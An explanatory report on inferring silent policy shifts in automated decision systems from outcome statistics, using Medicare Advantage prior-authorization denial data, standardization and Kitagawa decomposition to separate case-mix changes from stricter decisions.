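# Detecting unannounced policy changes in automated decision systems from outcome statistics

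## Why a changed outcome rate has more than one explanation

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or guides the staff who make them. Insurers use such systems for treatment requests, lenders for loan applications, welfare offices for benefit claims, and immigration authorities for deciding whether to detain or release people. Operators can change these systems without notice, and outsiders usually see only counts, such as how many requests the organization received and denied. Those counts are sometimes enough to show that a system has started treating the same kinds of cases differently, but often they are equally consistent with a system that treats cases as before and has received a different mix of them.

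Health insurance in the United States offers well-documented examples. Medicare is the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and older. Under Medicare Advantage, its privately run alternative, the government pays an insurer a set amount per enrollee, and the insurer must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers. More than half of Medicare beneficiaries now belong to such plans, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF. Nearly all of these plans use prior authorization, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Much of the dispute over denials concerns post-acute care, the care patients receive after a hospital stay. Here that includes skilled nursing facilities, inpatient rehabilitation facilities (which provide intensive therapy,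 for instance after a stroke) and long-term acute care hospitals, whose patients have several serious conditions and stay more than 25 days on average.

KFF found that UnitedHealth Group, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, denied 9.1% of prior authorization requests in 2023. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that the company denied 12.8% in 2024. Both figures include partial denials, such as approving only 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. The company may have become stricter. The rate could also have risen because enrollees asked for different treatments, or because the company stopped reviewing requests it nearly always approved.

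### The rate as a sum over strata

Here, a decision policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps a case to a decision, including the part that human reviewers play. A silent policy shift is a change in that rule that the operator does not announce to the people affected or to the regulator. *The Case for Temporal Transparency* (Ferreira, Zafar and Gummadi, 2016) treats the policy as an unknown function from inputs to outputs and proposes looking for changes in the outputs while the inputs stay roughly stable. The stability condition matters because a change in the inputs can change the outputs even when the policy stays the same.

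To see why, sort the cases into strata, groups alike on recorded features such as the type of service. For each stratum s, let wₛ be its share of all cases and rₛ the share of its cases that the insurer denies. The overall denial rate D is then

D = Σ wₛ × rₛ

where the sum runs over all strata and the shares add up to 1. The shares describe the case mix. The rates inside the strata are the nearest thing to a visible trace of the decision policy.

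For example, an insurer receives 1,000 requests, a quarter of them hard to justify. It denies 5% of the easy requests and 25% of the hard ones, so its overall denial rate is D = 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10%. A year later it publishes a denial rate of 15%. The table shows three ways the rate could have risen to 15%.

| Situation | Easy requests | Hard requests | Denial rate, easy | Denial rate, hard | Denials | Overall rate |
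|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 750 | 250 | 5% | 25% | 100 | 10% |
| More hard requests | 500 | 500 | 5% | 25% | 150 | 15% |
| Stricter decisions | 750 | 250 | 10% | 30% | 150 | 15% |
| 500 easy requests exempted from review | 250 | 250 | 5% | 25% | 75 | 15% |

Someone who sees only the 10% and then the 15% cannot tell which of the three explanations is correct. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the data are compatible with several values of the quantity of interest. With two strata, a single published rate cannot determine the three unknowns, which are the share of hard requests and the two denial rates. More data of the same kind, such as a larger insurer would have, makes the 15% more precise but does not resolve the ambiguity.

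The overall denial rate can also stay the same when the policy changes. If hard requests fell to a tenth of all requests while the insurer raised both denial rates by three points, to 8% and 28%, the overall rate would stay at 10%.

The same problem arises when analysts compare businesses instead of years. In 2025 UnitedHealth denied 17% of standard (non-urgent) requests in Medicare Advantage, 11% in Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, and 21% in the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) warns that enrollees' health and the services they use probably differ a good deal between these markets, and that the published figures do not allow anyone to identify what drives the gaps. (The 17% leaves out urgent requests, so it does not simply continue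 the series that ran from 9.1% to 12.8%.)

### Four causes of a changed rate

The simplest explanation is that the mix of cases changed. Denial rates vary widely between services, so a different mix can greatly change the overall rate. KFF reports that federal inspectors found Medicare Advantage insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals, 54% for inpatient rehabilitation and 12% for skilled nursing, compared with less than 8% for all services together. An insurer whose enrollees need more inpatient rehabilitation this year than last will deny a larger share of requests, even if it decides each one the same way as before.

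An operator can also change which cases enter the system. UnitedHealthcare cut its volume of prior authorizations by nearly 20% in 2023, according to its *Streamlining the prior authorization process for a better health care experience*. In October 2024 it launched a "Gold Card" program that lets some physician practices skip prior authorization for certain services, according to the American College of Physicians' *Major Insurer Launches Program Aimed at Reducing Prior Authorization Burden* (2024). To qualify, a provider group needs an approval rate of at least 92% in each of two consecutive years. The program therefore removes the requests the insurer was most likely to approve, and the denial rate on the rest tends to rise even if the insurer decides every remaining request as it would have before. UnitedHealthcare (2026) has announced that it will drop 30% of its remaining authorization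 requirements by the end of 2026.

Exemptions alone do not explain UnitedHealth's rise from 9.1% to 12.8%, because removing requests from the process cannot add denials. KFF counted 1.0 requests per UnitedHealth enrollee in both years, so denials rose from roughly 9 per 100 enrollees in 2023 to 13 in 2024, a difference too large to come from rounding. Either UnitedHealth received more requests of the kind that insurers deny, or its decisions became stricter, or both. Humana's denial rate, by contrast, rose from 3.5% to 5.8% while its requests per enrollee fell from 3.1 to 2.2. If Humana would have approved every missing request and nothing else had changed, the rate would have reached about 4.9%, so the drop in requests could account for more than half of the rise.

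Insurers with different denial rates can also have similar numbers of denials per enrollee. Elevance, another large insurer, denied only 4.2% of requests in 2024, but it reviewed three times as many requests per enrollee as UnitedHealth, and both companies issued about 13 denials per 100 enrollees.

Entry rules can also widen. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the number of post-acute requests CVS put through prior authorization grew faster than its enrollment, while its denial rate for those requests stayed roughly level. The rate therefore barely reflected the increase in patients who received denials.

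Most people who suspect a silent shift have a changed algorithm in mind. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requested procedures into those it could approve automatically and those it set aside for staff. According to committee minutes that the Subcommittee obtained, testing brought faster handling and a higher share of denials. Outcomes can also change without a new model. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the score that a model computes from the category that an organization attaches to it, such as "high risk" for every score above a threshold. Moving that threshold changes who gets flagged.

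An operator may not know that its own system has changed. Many organizations now build on language models that they rent from a provider. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the title phrase for changes that materially affect a deployed system's behavior without public disclosure. None of the nine providers they examined published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one described in its safety documents. One provider, DeepSeek, kept the same model name in service from May 2024 while running several successive versions under it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that making the buyer of a model responsible for continued checks gives the job to a party that neither makes the changes nor sees when they happen.

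A change in how human reviewers work can also shift the outcome rate, even if the software stays the same. Humana trained its reviewers on requests for long-term acute care hospitals, including strategies for explaining denials, and its denial rate for those hospitals then rose. Humana had also relaxed some requirements during the pandemic, which makes the rates harder to compare. The Subcommittee's evidence did not show how much Humana used automation in denials.

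Reviewers can drift without any training. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, model three ways in which people's use of a fixed algorithm changes as they get used to it. They may come to rely on it too much (automation bias), start to ignore its warnings (alert fatigue), or learn when to trust it. Wang and Baiocchi define the habituation effect as the difference between outcomes when a decision-maker has had the tool all along and when the same person sees it for the first time. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials they reviewed took such adaptation into account. A trial in which a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others provides a little direct evidence. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 71% of the time, and in the cases where the judge saw it, agreement was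 somewhat higher on days when more cases came with one. The correlation was weak (0.26), and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) treats it only as suggestive.

These causes can also trigger one another. KFF lists the burden of an insurer's process among the likely reasons that requests per enrollee differ between companies. If a stricter policy leads doctors to stop sending requests they expect to be denied, the case mix changes, and the denial rate may return to its earlier level.

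### Why outcomes show software and staff together

UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS all told the Subcommittee that their automation can only approve requests, and that people make every denial on medical grounds. Even if that is true, the software can still change the denial rate.

Suppose a company's software never denies requests itself, but approves 60% of them and sends the other 40% to human reviewers, who deny a quarter of those. The overall denial rate is 10%. If the company tightens its criteria so that the software approves only 40%, and reviewers still deny a quarter of the requests they see, the rate rises to 15%. (In practice the additional requests would probably be easier to approve than the ones reviewers already saw, so the rise would be smaller.) The rate would also reach 15% if the software's criteria stayed the same and reviewers became stricter on their own, denying 37.5%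 of the original 40%.

Outcome counts record only final decisions, which depend on both what the software passes on and what people do with it, so the counts alone can't show which of the two changed. Raji and colleagues argue that an automated system can affect outcomes only by influencing the decisions that people or organizations take. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that even a perfect prediction tool may therefore change nothing if decision-makers ignore it. Outcomes can also change when the software does not. Kentucky's House Bill 463 of 2011, for example, required judges to give more weight to a pretrial risk score. A jump in detention or release after that date would reflect the new instruction to judges and would not show that the formula behind the score had changed.

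The joint policy is the right thing to measure if a patient wants to know whether the insurer now treats people like her worse, but a regulator can rarely tell from outcomes alone whether a particular model is responsible.

### What each grade of data allows

How much an outsider can infer depends mostly on how finely the operator breaks down its figures. Totals give the overall rate D and, with enrollment figures, the number of denials per person. They can show that something changed and occasionally rule out an explanation, as they rule out exemptions as the full explanation at UnitedHealth, but they generally can't separate the shares wₛ from the rates rₛ.

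Counts by stratum, such as requests and denials for each type of service, let an analyst check whether the denial rate rose within skilled nursing or whether skilled nursing became a larger share of all requests. But a stratum is only as uniform as the features that define it. Gold Card exemptions, for example, remove the most reliably approved practices from the counts for every service they cover, so the denial rate for outpatient surgery can rise among the remaining practices with no change in policy. In these counts, a change in cases that the strata don't capture looks the same as a change in decisions.

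Case records contain one line per request, ideally with the patient's condition, the date, the software's output, the reviewer's action and the final decision. An analyst can use them to compare very similar cases from before and after a suspected change. If the records include the software's output, the analyst can also distinguish changes in the software from changes in how staff use it, by checking whether recommendations changed for similar cases and whether reviewers began to follow them more often. Organizations seldom release data that link the software's output to the final decisions. Raji and colleagues observe that New York City publishes extensive material on the evaluation of its pretrial risk tool, but not how release decisions vary with the score. Even full records omit what nobody wrote down, such as how frail a patient looked to the doctor who made the request.

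### Detecting, dating, attributing and judging a change

"The system changed" can mean several things, which need different evidence. Detecting a change means showing that a rate moved by more than chance would explain. Dating it means finding when it happened, which is only possible to within the reporting interval. Annual totals, for example, would not separate a model update in February 2024 from a program that began that October.

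Most arguments go wrong at attribution, the step of choosing among the four causes. Ferreira and colleagues applied their method to the daily number of street stops by New York police from 2006 to 2013 and found 31 change points, dates at which the series began to behave differently. They attributed 16 to the seasons and 6 to unusual events such as Hurricane Sandy. They attributed the remaining 9 to changes in police policy, only one of which the police had announced. They reasoned by elimination, so they would have counted a change as a policy change if its real cause was one they hadn't thought of.

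Deciding whether a change was wrongful requires a standard from outside the statistics. No rule requires a Medicare Advantage insurer to deny different services at equal rates. The legal test is whether a given request met Medicare's coverage criteria. When UnitedHealthcare's test model raised denials, the reason recorded in the minutes was "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review." If that was true, the extra denials corrected mistakes; otherwise, patients stood to lose care they were entitled to. The denial rate would be the same in either case, and only the medical files could show whether the extra denials were correct.

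## What regulators are told, and what totals hide

Medicare Advantage insurers report their decisions to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. CMS has collected yearly totals for several years, and since March 2026 insurers must also post some percentages on their websites. CMS is introducing a third collection through a voluntary pilot, with one record for every request. Only these individual records would show whether an insurer had become stricter about a particular kind of care.

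### What Medicare Advantage insurers report

CMS's *Medicare Part C Reporting Requirements* (2025) sets the rules for the yearly totals from Medicare Advantage, whose statutory name is Part C. By the last Monday of February, each insurer files figures for every quarter of the previous year. It reports how many requests it approved in full, approved in part and denied, how many the requesters withdrew, how many it dismissed as invalid, and how appeals ended. The figures cover a whole contract, which usually includes several plans, and the form does not break them down by service. Insurers file case-by-case records only for decisions they later reopen.

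These totals arrive late. A change in January 2024 could first appear in the figures insurers filed in February 2025, and KFF published its analysis of the 2024 data in January 2026. The series can also be incomplete, because if a contract ends before July 1, the insurer files nothing on it for that year or the year before.

The website figures come sooner, about three months after the year ends. An insurer must post the shares of requests it approved and denied, with urgent requests listed separately. It must also post the share of appeals that led to approval and its average and median response times. Each figure combines all medical services except drugs. CMS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting*, a template updated in July 2026, recommends that insurers give counts as well as percentages, but the underlying rule does not require counts.

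Insurers differ in whether they publish the number of requests. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* shows that the insurer approved 40,522 of 42,983 non-urgent requests under one contract, which leaves 2,461, or 5.7%, not approved. Wellpoint posted only percentages for one of its contracts, with 93.0% approved and 7.0% denied. Without the number of requests, nobody can judge how much the 7.0% might vary by chance, or combine the urgent and non-urgent rates into one. Select Health's figures also include reviews of care already under way, many of which CMS leaves out of the yearly totals, so the figures and the totals may not match even for the same contract and year.

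Missing request counts can also make denial rates appear to shift. KFF calculated that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.7% of requests in 2024 and, using the website figures, 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025. Part of that gap probably arises because KFF had no request counts for 2025 and weighted each insurer by enrollment, which gives more influence to companies that review few requests and deny many of them. Two insurers with equal enrollment and the 2024 figures of UnitedHealth and Elevance would have an average denial rate of 8.5% when weighted by enrollment but about 6.4% when weighted by requests. The 2025 figure also covers only the six largest insurers and excludes urgent requests.

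CMS proposed in 2026 to make counts compulsory and to fix the denominators. According to KFF, the proposal still contains no breakdown by service.

The agency had earlier declined to require such a breakdown, saying that the volume of information could overwhelm readers. It changed course in August 2024, and in September 2025 the White House budget office approved a collection covering all Medicare Advantage plans. LeadingAge's *CMS Shifts MA Data Collection Initiative to a Voluntary Pilot* notes that the approved version gave its starting date as "January 1, 20XX". A December 2025 CMS memo to insurers, *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (Mulcahy, 2025), announced that volunteers would submit data first. Mulcahy expected their first submissions in late 2026 and an extension to all plans in 2027.

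In the draft specifications, each record holds the service code, the diagnosis, the dates of the request and the decision, the outcome and the main reason for any denial. It also shows whether the insurer applied its own coverage criteria and whether an outside company took part. Case numbers link each request to any later appeal or payment claim. Insurers would file the records about two months after each quarter ends. The draft has no field for whether software made or recommended the decision, so analysts could not use these records to separate a change in software from a change in staff behavior.

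The public may not see these records soon, or at all. CMS has said only that it "will consider ways to publicize" them while protecting patients' privacy, and KFF expects it to be several years before they are available.

### How a small category disappears in a total

UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate in Medicare Advantage rose from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Over the same period, its denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7%. The Subcommittee's counts of requests imply that annual post-acute denials rose from about 22,000 to about 74,000.

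Anyone comparing insurers by their totals would have thought UnitedHealthcare unusually steady. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, KFF found that the denial rate rose from 5.7% to 7.4% in those years, more than five times as many percentage points. (The two sources may not treat partial denials the same way, so the comparison is rough.)

The arithmetic follows from the formula for the overall rate as a weighted sum. If the case mix stays fixed, a change in one category's denial rate moves the total by

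ΔD = w × Δr

where w is the category's share of all requests and Δr is the change in its rate. With a share of 2% and a rise of 14 points, the total moves by 0.02 × 14 = 0.28 points. That is about as much as UnitedHealthcare's total moved in three years. An auditor who investigates only when a total moves by a full point would not react until the denial rate in such a category had risen by 50 points.

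The 2% is an illustration, and post-acute care almost certainly made up a larger share of UnitedHealthcare's requests. The company received about 327,000 post-acute requests in 2022. The three largest insurers together covered 58% of just over 30 million enrollees in 2023, and UnitedHealthcare received 0.9 requests per enrollee in 2022, according to *KFF*, a Fierce Healthcare news report on KFF's figures. Even if UnitedHealthcare had covered the entire 58%, post-acute care would have made up about 2% of its requests.

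The small change in the overall denial rate is more informative if post-acute care makes up a larger share of requests. At a 4% share, the rise in post-acute denials alone would have added almost 0.6 points to the overall rate. For that rate to end at 7.6%, the denial rate for all other requests would have had to fall from about 7.2% to 7.0%.

Home health care may account for some of that offset. UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many home health requests in 2022 as in 2021. The company told the Subcommittee that it had begun to require authorization for some home health services. Its denial rate for home health fell over the period. If it approved most of the added requests, they lowered the overall denial rate while post-acute denials raised it.

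The Subcommittee recommended that CMS collect figures by service and set a fixed year-to-year increase that would trigger an audit. CMS already checks the yearly totals for outliers, but it compares each filing with the rest of the program and uses the resulting alerts only to give insurers a chance to correct their data.

### When the denominator changes

A company's denial rate can stay nearly constant while it issues many more denials, as happened at CVS. Between 2019 and 2022, the number of post-acute requests that CVS put through prior authorization rose by 57.5%, while its enrollment grew by roughly 40%. Denials of these requests rose by 70%, from about 36,000 to 61,000. The Subcommittee described CVS's post-acute denial rate as relatively stable. Based on the underlying counts, the rate was about 24% in 2019 and 26% in 2022.

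Dividing by enrollment makes the change easier to see:

denials per enrollee = requests per enrollee × denial rate

At CVS, post-acute requests per enrollee rose by about 12% and the denial rate by about 8%, so denials per enrollee rose by about 21%. More than half of that increase came from the rise in requests, which the denial rate doesn't measure.

The company's total requests across all services grew at almost the same rate as enrollment, so the extra growth was specific to post-acute care. The Subcommittee concluded that CVS appeared to have subjected more of this care to review. Judging from the counts alone, requests could also have grown because enrollees needed more of it.

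A denial rate can also rise because its denominator shrinks. UnitedHealthcare (2023) scheduled a cut of nearly 20% in authorizations in two steps, on September 1 and November 1, with different lists of procedures for different plans. If it had previously approved all the requests that the cut removed, the cut alone would raise a denial rate of 8% to 10%.

The new website rules require insurers to publish a list of all medical services that need prior authorization, with descriptions that patients can understand. An analyst who saves each version can see which services were added or removed. Once counts by service exist, the analyst can also recompute the denial rate for services that stayed on the list throughout. The list does not show which doctors are exempt.

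### Ways to keep a shift out of the counts

An operator that knows a regulator is watching its denial rate can lower the rate without approving more care. Insurers can also make each of the following changes for ordinary reasons, and the counts look the same whatever the motive.

Encouraging withdrawals is perhaps the simplest way for an insurer to lower its reported denial rate. CMS's technical specifications for the yearly totals exclude withdrawn and dismissed requests from the number of decisions. Suppose an insurer would deny 100 of 1,000 requests. If it persuades the doctors behind 40 of those 100 to withdraw, it decides 960 requests and denies 60. Its denial rate falls from 10% to 6.3%, although the same 100 patients go without the care their doctors requested. Insurers report withdrawals separately to CMS, so a regulator can add them back, but the template for the website figures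 has no line for them.

How to count partial approvals is less clear. KFF counts them as denials, and 73% of the denials it counted in 2024 were full denials. Counting partial approvals as approvals would have cut that year's denial rate from 7.7% to about 5.6%. If an insurer started approving a few days or sessions where it once refused requests outright, its count of full denials would fall. The website template has no separate category for partial approvals, only "approved" and "denied".

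An insurer might also approve a different service from the one the doctor requested, such as nursing visits at home instead of a stay in a rehabilitation hospital. The pilot's draft specifications include a question about whether the approved service differed from the requested one, even for decisions that the insurer records as fully favorable. The yearly totals don't show these differences.

An insurer can also shift its refusals to another stage. CMS's yearly totals leave out reviews of patients already in a skilled nursing facility unless the review ends in a formal coverage decision. They also leave out decisions by the outside organizations patients can turn to when an insurer stops paying for a stay. An insurer could therefore approve more admissions but stop paying for stays sooner. Its denial rate would fall, even if patients received fewer days of care overall, unless each early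 ending was counted as a formal decision.

Refusals can move from before treatment to after it in the same way. If an insurer stops requiring prior authorization for a procedure and later refuses to pay for it, that refusal is not a prior authorization denial. The yearly totals exclude payment claims from doctors and hospitals under contract with the insurer, so a refusal of one of those claims may appear in neither set of public figures. The pilot would collect payment decisions, including those on claims from contracted providers.

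Reclassification becomes a concern once regulators collect figures by service. Under the draft specifications, insurers identify a service by its standard procedure code, or write in its name if no code applies. If an insurer renames a service or moves it to a broader category, the old data series appears to end and a new one to begin, and a rise in denials at that point is easy to attribute to the reclassification.

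An insurer can also offset a rise in denials without relabeling any requests. To cancel a 14-point rise in a category with 2% of requests, it would have to lower its denial rate on the other 98% by only 0.29 points, or about 3 requests in every 1,000. It could also start reviewing a service that it always approves. If that increased the number of requests by a quarter, an overall denial rate of 10% would fall to 8%. Publishing rates for each service would address both problems, since opposite movements would then appear on separate lines.

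### How other reporting schemes compare

Traditional Medicare requires prior authorization for far fewer services, but CMS reports on it in more detail. Its annual reports give counts for three categories: certain outpatient hospital services, non-emergency ambulance transport and medical equipment. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2024, the number of reviews rose from 216,571 to 628,243, while the denial rate rose from 24.8% to 28.8% and then fell to 22.9%. CMS introduces new requirements through published rules with effective dates, so an analyst can compare each change in these figures with known additions, such as the spinal joint injections added in July 2023.

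The reports for 2023 and 2024 present appeals differently from the earlier ones and appear to include a wider range of reviews, so KFF reported appeals and their outcomes for 2022 only.

In 2025 Massachusetts conducted a special examination of insurers in its private market and required them to report counts by service, including prescription drugs. The state published an analysis in 2026 and then barred prior authorization for many services, including some that insurers had nearly always approved. The data were detailed enough to guide regulation, but they could serve as a baseline for detecting a shift only if the state repeated the examination with the same categories.

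| Scheme | Finest detail | Frequency | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage yearly totals | Contract and quarter | Yearly | About 2 months to CMS; 13 months to KFF's analysis of 2024 |
| Medicare Advantage website figures | Contract and year | Yearly | About 3 months |
| Medicare Advantage service-level collection (draft) | Individual request | Quarterly | About 2 months to CMS; no date for the public |
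| Traditional Medicare reports | Service category and fiscal year | Yearly | Less than 16 months for fiscal 2024 |
| Massachusetts examination | Service category | Once | Examination in 2025, analysis in 2026 |

Medicare Advantage thus has either prompt public figures with little detail or detailed records that the public may never see.

### What operators must disclose about changes

None of the federal collections requires insurers to report changes to their software. When CMS wrote its 2024 rule on prior authorization, commenters asked it to make insurers disclose the software and artificial intelligence tools they used and the people involved in each decision. CMS replied that the benefit did not outweigh the extra work for insurers. The Subcommittee objected that, without this information, it is hard to see how CMS could check that insurers use such tools only for permitted purposes.

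A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report the number and percentage of certain requests that they approved or denied through technology such as artificial intelligence, according to KFF. A sudden rise in that percentage would suggest a change in procedure. But the percentage would not change if an insurer replaced one model with a stricter one and used it for the same share of requests.

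The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating changes themselves. The provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software for assessing people's credit, must complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment if it undergoes a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a later change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

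This test differs from an outside auditor's question because it concerns compliance and purpose and sets no threshold for how much outcomes change. A lender could plan in its original assessment to adjust the score at which it refuses a loan. Making that adjustment later might sharply increase refusals without counting as a substantial modification under the Act. The provider of a credit system generally carries out the assessment itself, and its duty to repeat the assessment does not require it to tell loan applicants that the system has changed.

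These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. Until then, outcome figures remain one of the few ways outsiders can notice an unannounced change.

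### The minimum table an auditor needs

An auditor can do a lot without case records if the counts are broken down by service, month, stage of the process and type of decision. The figures below are invented and cover skilled nursing requests at one insurer in a single month.

| Stage | Received | Withdrawn or dismissed | Approved as requested | Approved in part or changed | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
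| Request before admission | 1,000 | 40 | 790 | 60 | 110 |
| Review during the stay | 600 | 10 | 430 | 60 | 100 |
| Appeal to the insurer | 50 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| Review by an outside body | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Payment claim after care | 780 | 10 | 720 | 20 | 30 |

The outcomes in each row add up to the number of requests received, so every request has a recorded outcome. An insurer that encouraged withdrawals would lower the figure in the last column and raise the figure under "withdrawn or dismissed". Decisions to end stays early would appear in the second row, and refusals to pay after treatment would appear in the last row. The auditor also needs the insurer's monthly enrollment, to catch growth in requests like that at CVS, and the list of services that required authorization at the time.

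Monthly counts should group cases by the date of the request. CMS's yearly totals use the date of the decision, so if an insurer clears a backlog in April, its decisions on March's requests count toward the second quarter instead of the first. Monthly counts by decision date would move some requests from the end of each month into the next. Counting by request date would require only a short wait for decisions. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to decide non-urgent requests within 7 days and urgent ones within 72 hours, with extensions of up to 14 days in some circumstances. Insurers that keep to those limits will have made their initial decisions on a month's requests within three weeks of the end of that month.

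The comparison works only if the definitions stay fixed. CMS revises its specifications regularly, and the 2026 edition for the yearly totals removed a passage of definitions for the section on coverage decisions. A dated list of procedure codes should therefore define each service. When the list changes, the insurer should report several months under both the old and new versions, so that an auditor can measure how much of any jump comes from the new list.

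## Separating changed cases from changed decisions

When an insurer breaks its figures down by service, an analyst can recompute the denial rate as if the mix of requests had stayed fixed. This is called standardization. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace both of its main forms to 1844, when the actuary Neison objected to comparing English districts by average age at death. He pointed out that no two districts had the same mix of ages, so the averages were a poor guide to which district was healthier. His methods carry over directly, with types of treatment in place of ages and denials in place of deaths.

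### Holding the case mix fixed

Direct standardization applies the new denial rates to the old mix of cases. With a prime (′) marking the later year's shares and denial rates, the directly standardized rate for that year is

D* = Σ wₛ × rₛ′

In the earlier example, hard requests rose from 250 to 500 out of 1,000, and the overall denial rate rose from 10% to 15%. If the insurer still denies 5% of easy requests and 25% of hard ones, the standardized rate is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10%, so the whole increase came from the change in the mix of requests.

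Indirect standardization applies the old denial rates to the new cases. If nₛ′ is the number of requests in stratum s in the later year, the earlier policy would have produced

E = Σ nₛ′ × rₛ

denials. The analyst compares this expected number with the observed number O. A ratio O/E above 1 means that the insurer denied more requests than it would have at its old rates. In the example, E = 500 × 5% + 500 × 25% = 150, which equals the observed number, so the ratio is 1. The method does not require the later year's denials to be broken down by stratum, only the requests. That helps when an operator publishes detailed volumes but a single total for denials.

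The best-studied use of this ratio is comparing hospital death rates. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* describes how analysts calculate expected deaths from each patient's reason for admission, age, sex, other illnesses and the deprivation of the area. Keiding and Clayton give an approximate standard error for the ratio, √O / E. With 150 observed and 150 expected denials, the standard error is about 0.08, so a ratio of 1.1 at that volume could easily be due to chance.

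The ratio can mislead an analyst who tracks it over several years. Suppose the insurer doubles its denial rate for easy requests to 10% and leaves the rate for hard ones at 25%. In a year with 800 easy and 200 hard requests, it denies 130, against 90 expected at the original rates, a ratio of 1.44. In a later year with 200 easy and 800 hard requests, it denies 220 against 210 expected, and the ratio falls to 1.05 even though the policy hasn't changed between the two years. The statistician Yule recognised this problem in 1934 and called the indirect approach "hardly a method of standardisation at all", according to Keiding and Clayton. The problem can be large in practice. *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios* examined units for very premature babies and found five pairs whose ratios differed by more than 20% even though the units admitted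 similar proportions of babies at each level of risk.

Direct standardization avoids this fault because it gives every year the same weights. But it needs cases in every stratum every year, and narrow strata are often empty. When *Direct risk standardisation* applied the method to 146 English hospitals, every hospital lacked patients with some combinations of characteristics, and the weights for the remaining combinations often added up to less than 0.8 instead of 1.

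### The Kitagawa decomposition

Standardization gives a corrected rate. An auditor usually also wants to know how much of a change came from the cases and how much from the decisions. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a formula for this in 1955:

D′ − D = Σ (rₛ′ − rₛ) × (wₛ + wₛ′)/2 + Σ (wₛ′ − wₛ) × (rₛ + rₛ′)/2

The first sum is the rate effect, which weights the change in each stratum's denial rate by that stratum's average share of requests over the two years. The second is the mix effect, which weights the change in each stratum's share by that stratum's average denial rate. The two add up exactly to the change in the overall rate. The rate effect also equals the difference between two directly standardized rates that both use the average mix, as *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) notes.

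Averaging the two years is one way to divide the part of the total change that comes from the mix and the rates changing together, for instance when a category grows and the insurer also becomes stricter about it. Kitagawa's averages split this joint part evenly between the mix effect and the rate effect. Calculating the rate effect with the old mix puts the joint part in the mix effect, while using the new mix puts it in the rate effect. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) shows that these last two versions can give quite different answers when the joint part is large. Kitagawa also proposed a version that reports the joint part separately, which is safer when it is big enough to matter.

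Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) point out in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that the formula requires only shares and rates, so outsiders can apply it to published tables without access to individual medical records.

### Post-acute denials in 2019 and 2022

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the number of requests and the denial rate for each type of post-acute facility at three insurers. It did not decompose the changes, so the decomposition below is an original calculation from its table.

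| Insurer and facility type | Share of requests, 2019 | Share, 2022 | Denial rate, 2019 | Denial rate, 2022 | Rate effect (points) | Mix effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UnitedHealthcare** | | | | | | |
| Skilled nursing | 83.6% | 83.3% | 1.4% | 12.6% | +9.3 | 0.0 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 13.4% | 14.2% | 43.6% | 71.4% | +3.8 | +0.5 |
| Long-term acute care | 3.0% | 2.6% | 53.7% | 83.7% | +0.8 | −0.3 |
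| All three | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 22.8% | +14.0 | +0.1 |
| **Humana** | | | | | | |
| Skilled nursing | 72.0% | 61.3% | 7.1% | 6.3% | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 21.6% | 30.5% | 55.4% | 51.3% | −1.1 | +4.7 |
| Long-term acute care | 6.3% | 8.3% | 57.3% | 61.4% | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 20.7% | 24.6% | −1.3 | +5.1 |

To follow one row, take skilled nursing at UnitedHealthcare. Its denial rate rose by 12.6 − 1.4 = 11.2 points. Its average share of requests was 83.4%, and 0.834 × 11.2 gives a rate effect of 9.3 points. Its share fell by 0.3 points, which multiplied by the average denial rate of 7.0% gives a mix effect close to zero. (Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. The Subcommittee's own overall rates for UnitedHealthcare, 8.7% and 22.7%, differ slightly from those in the table, which come from its rounded rates by facility.)

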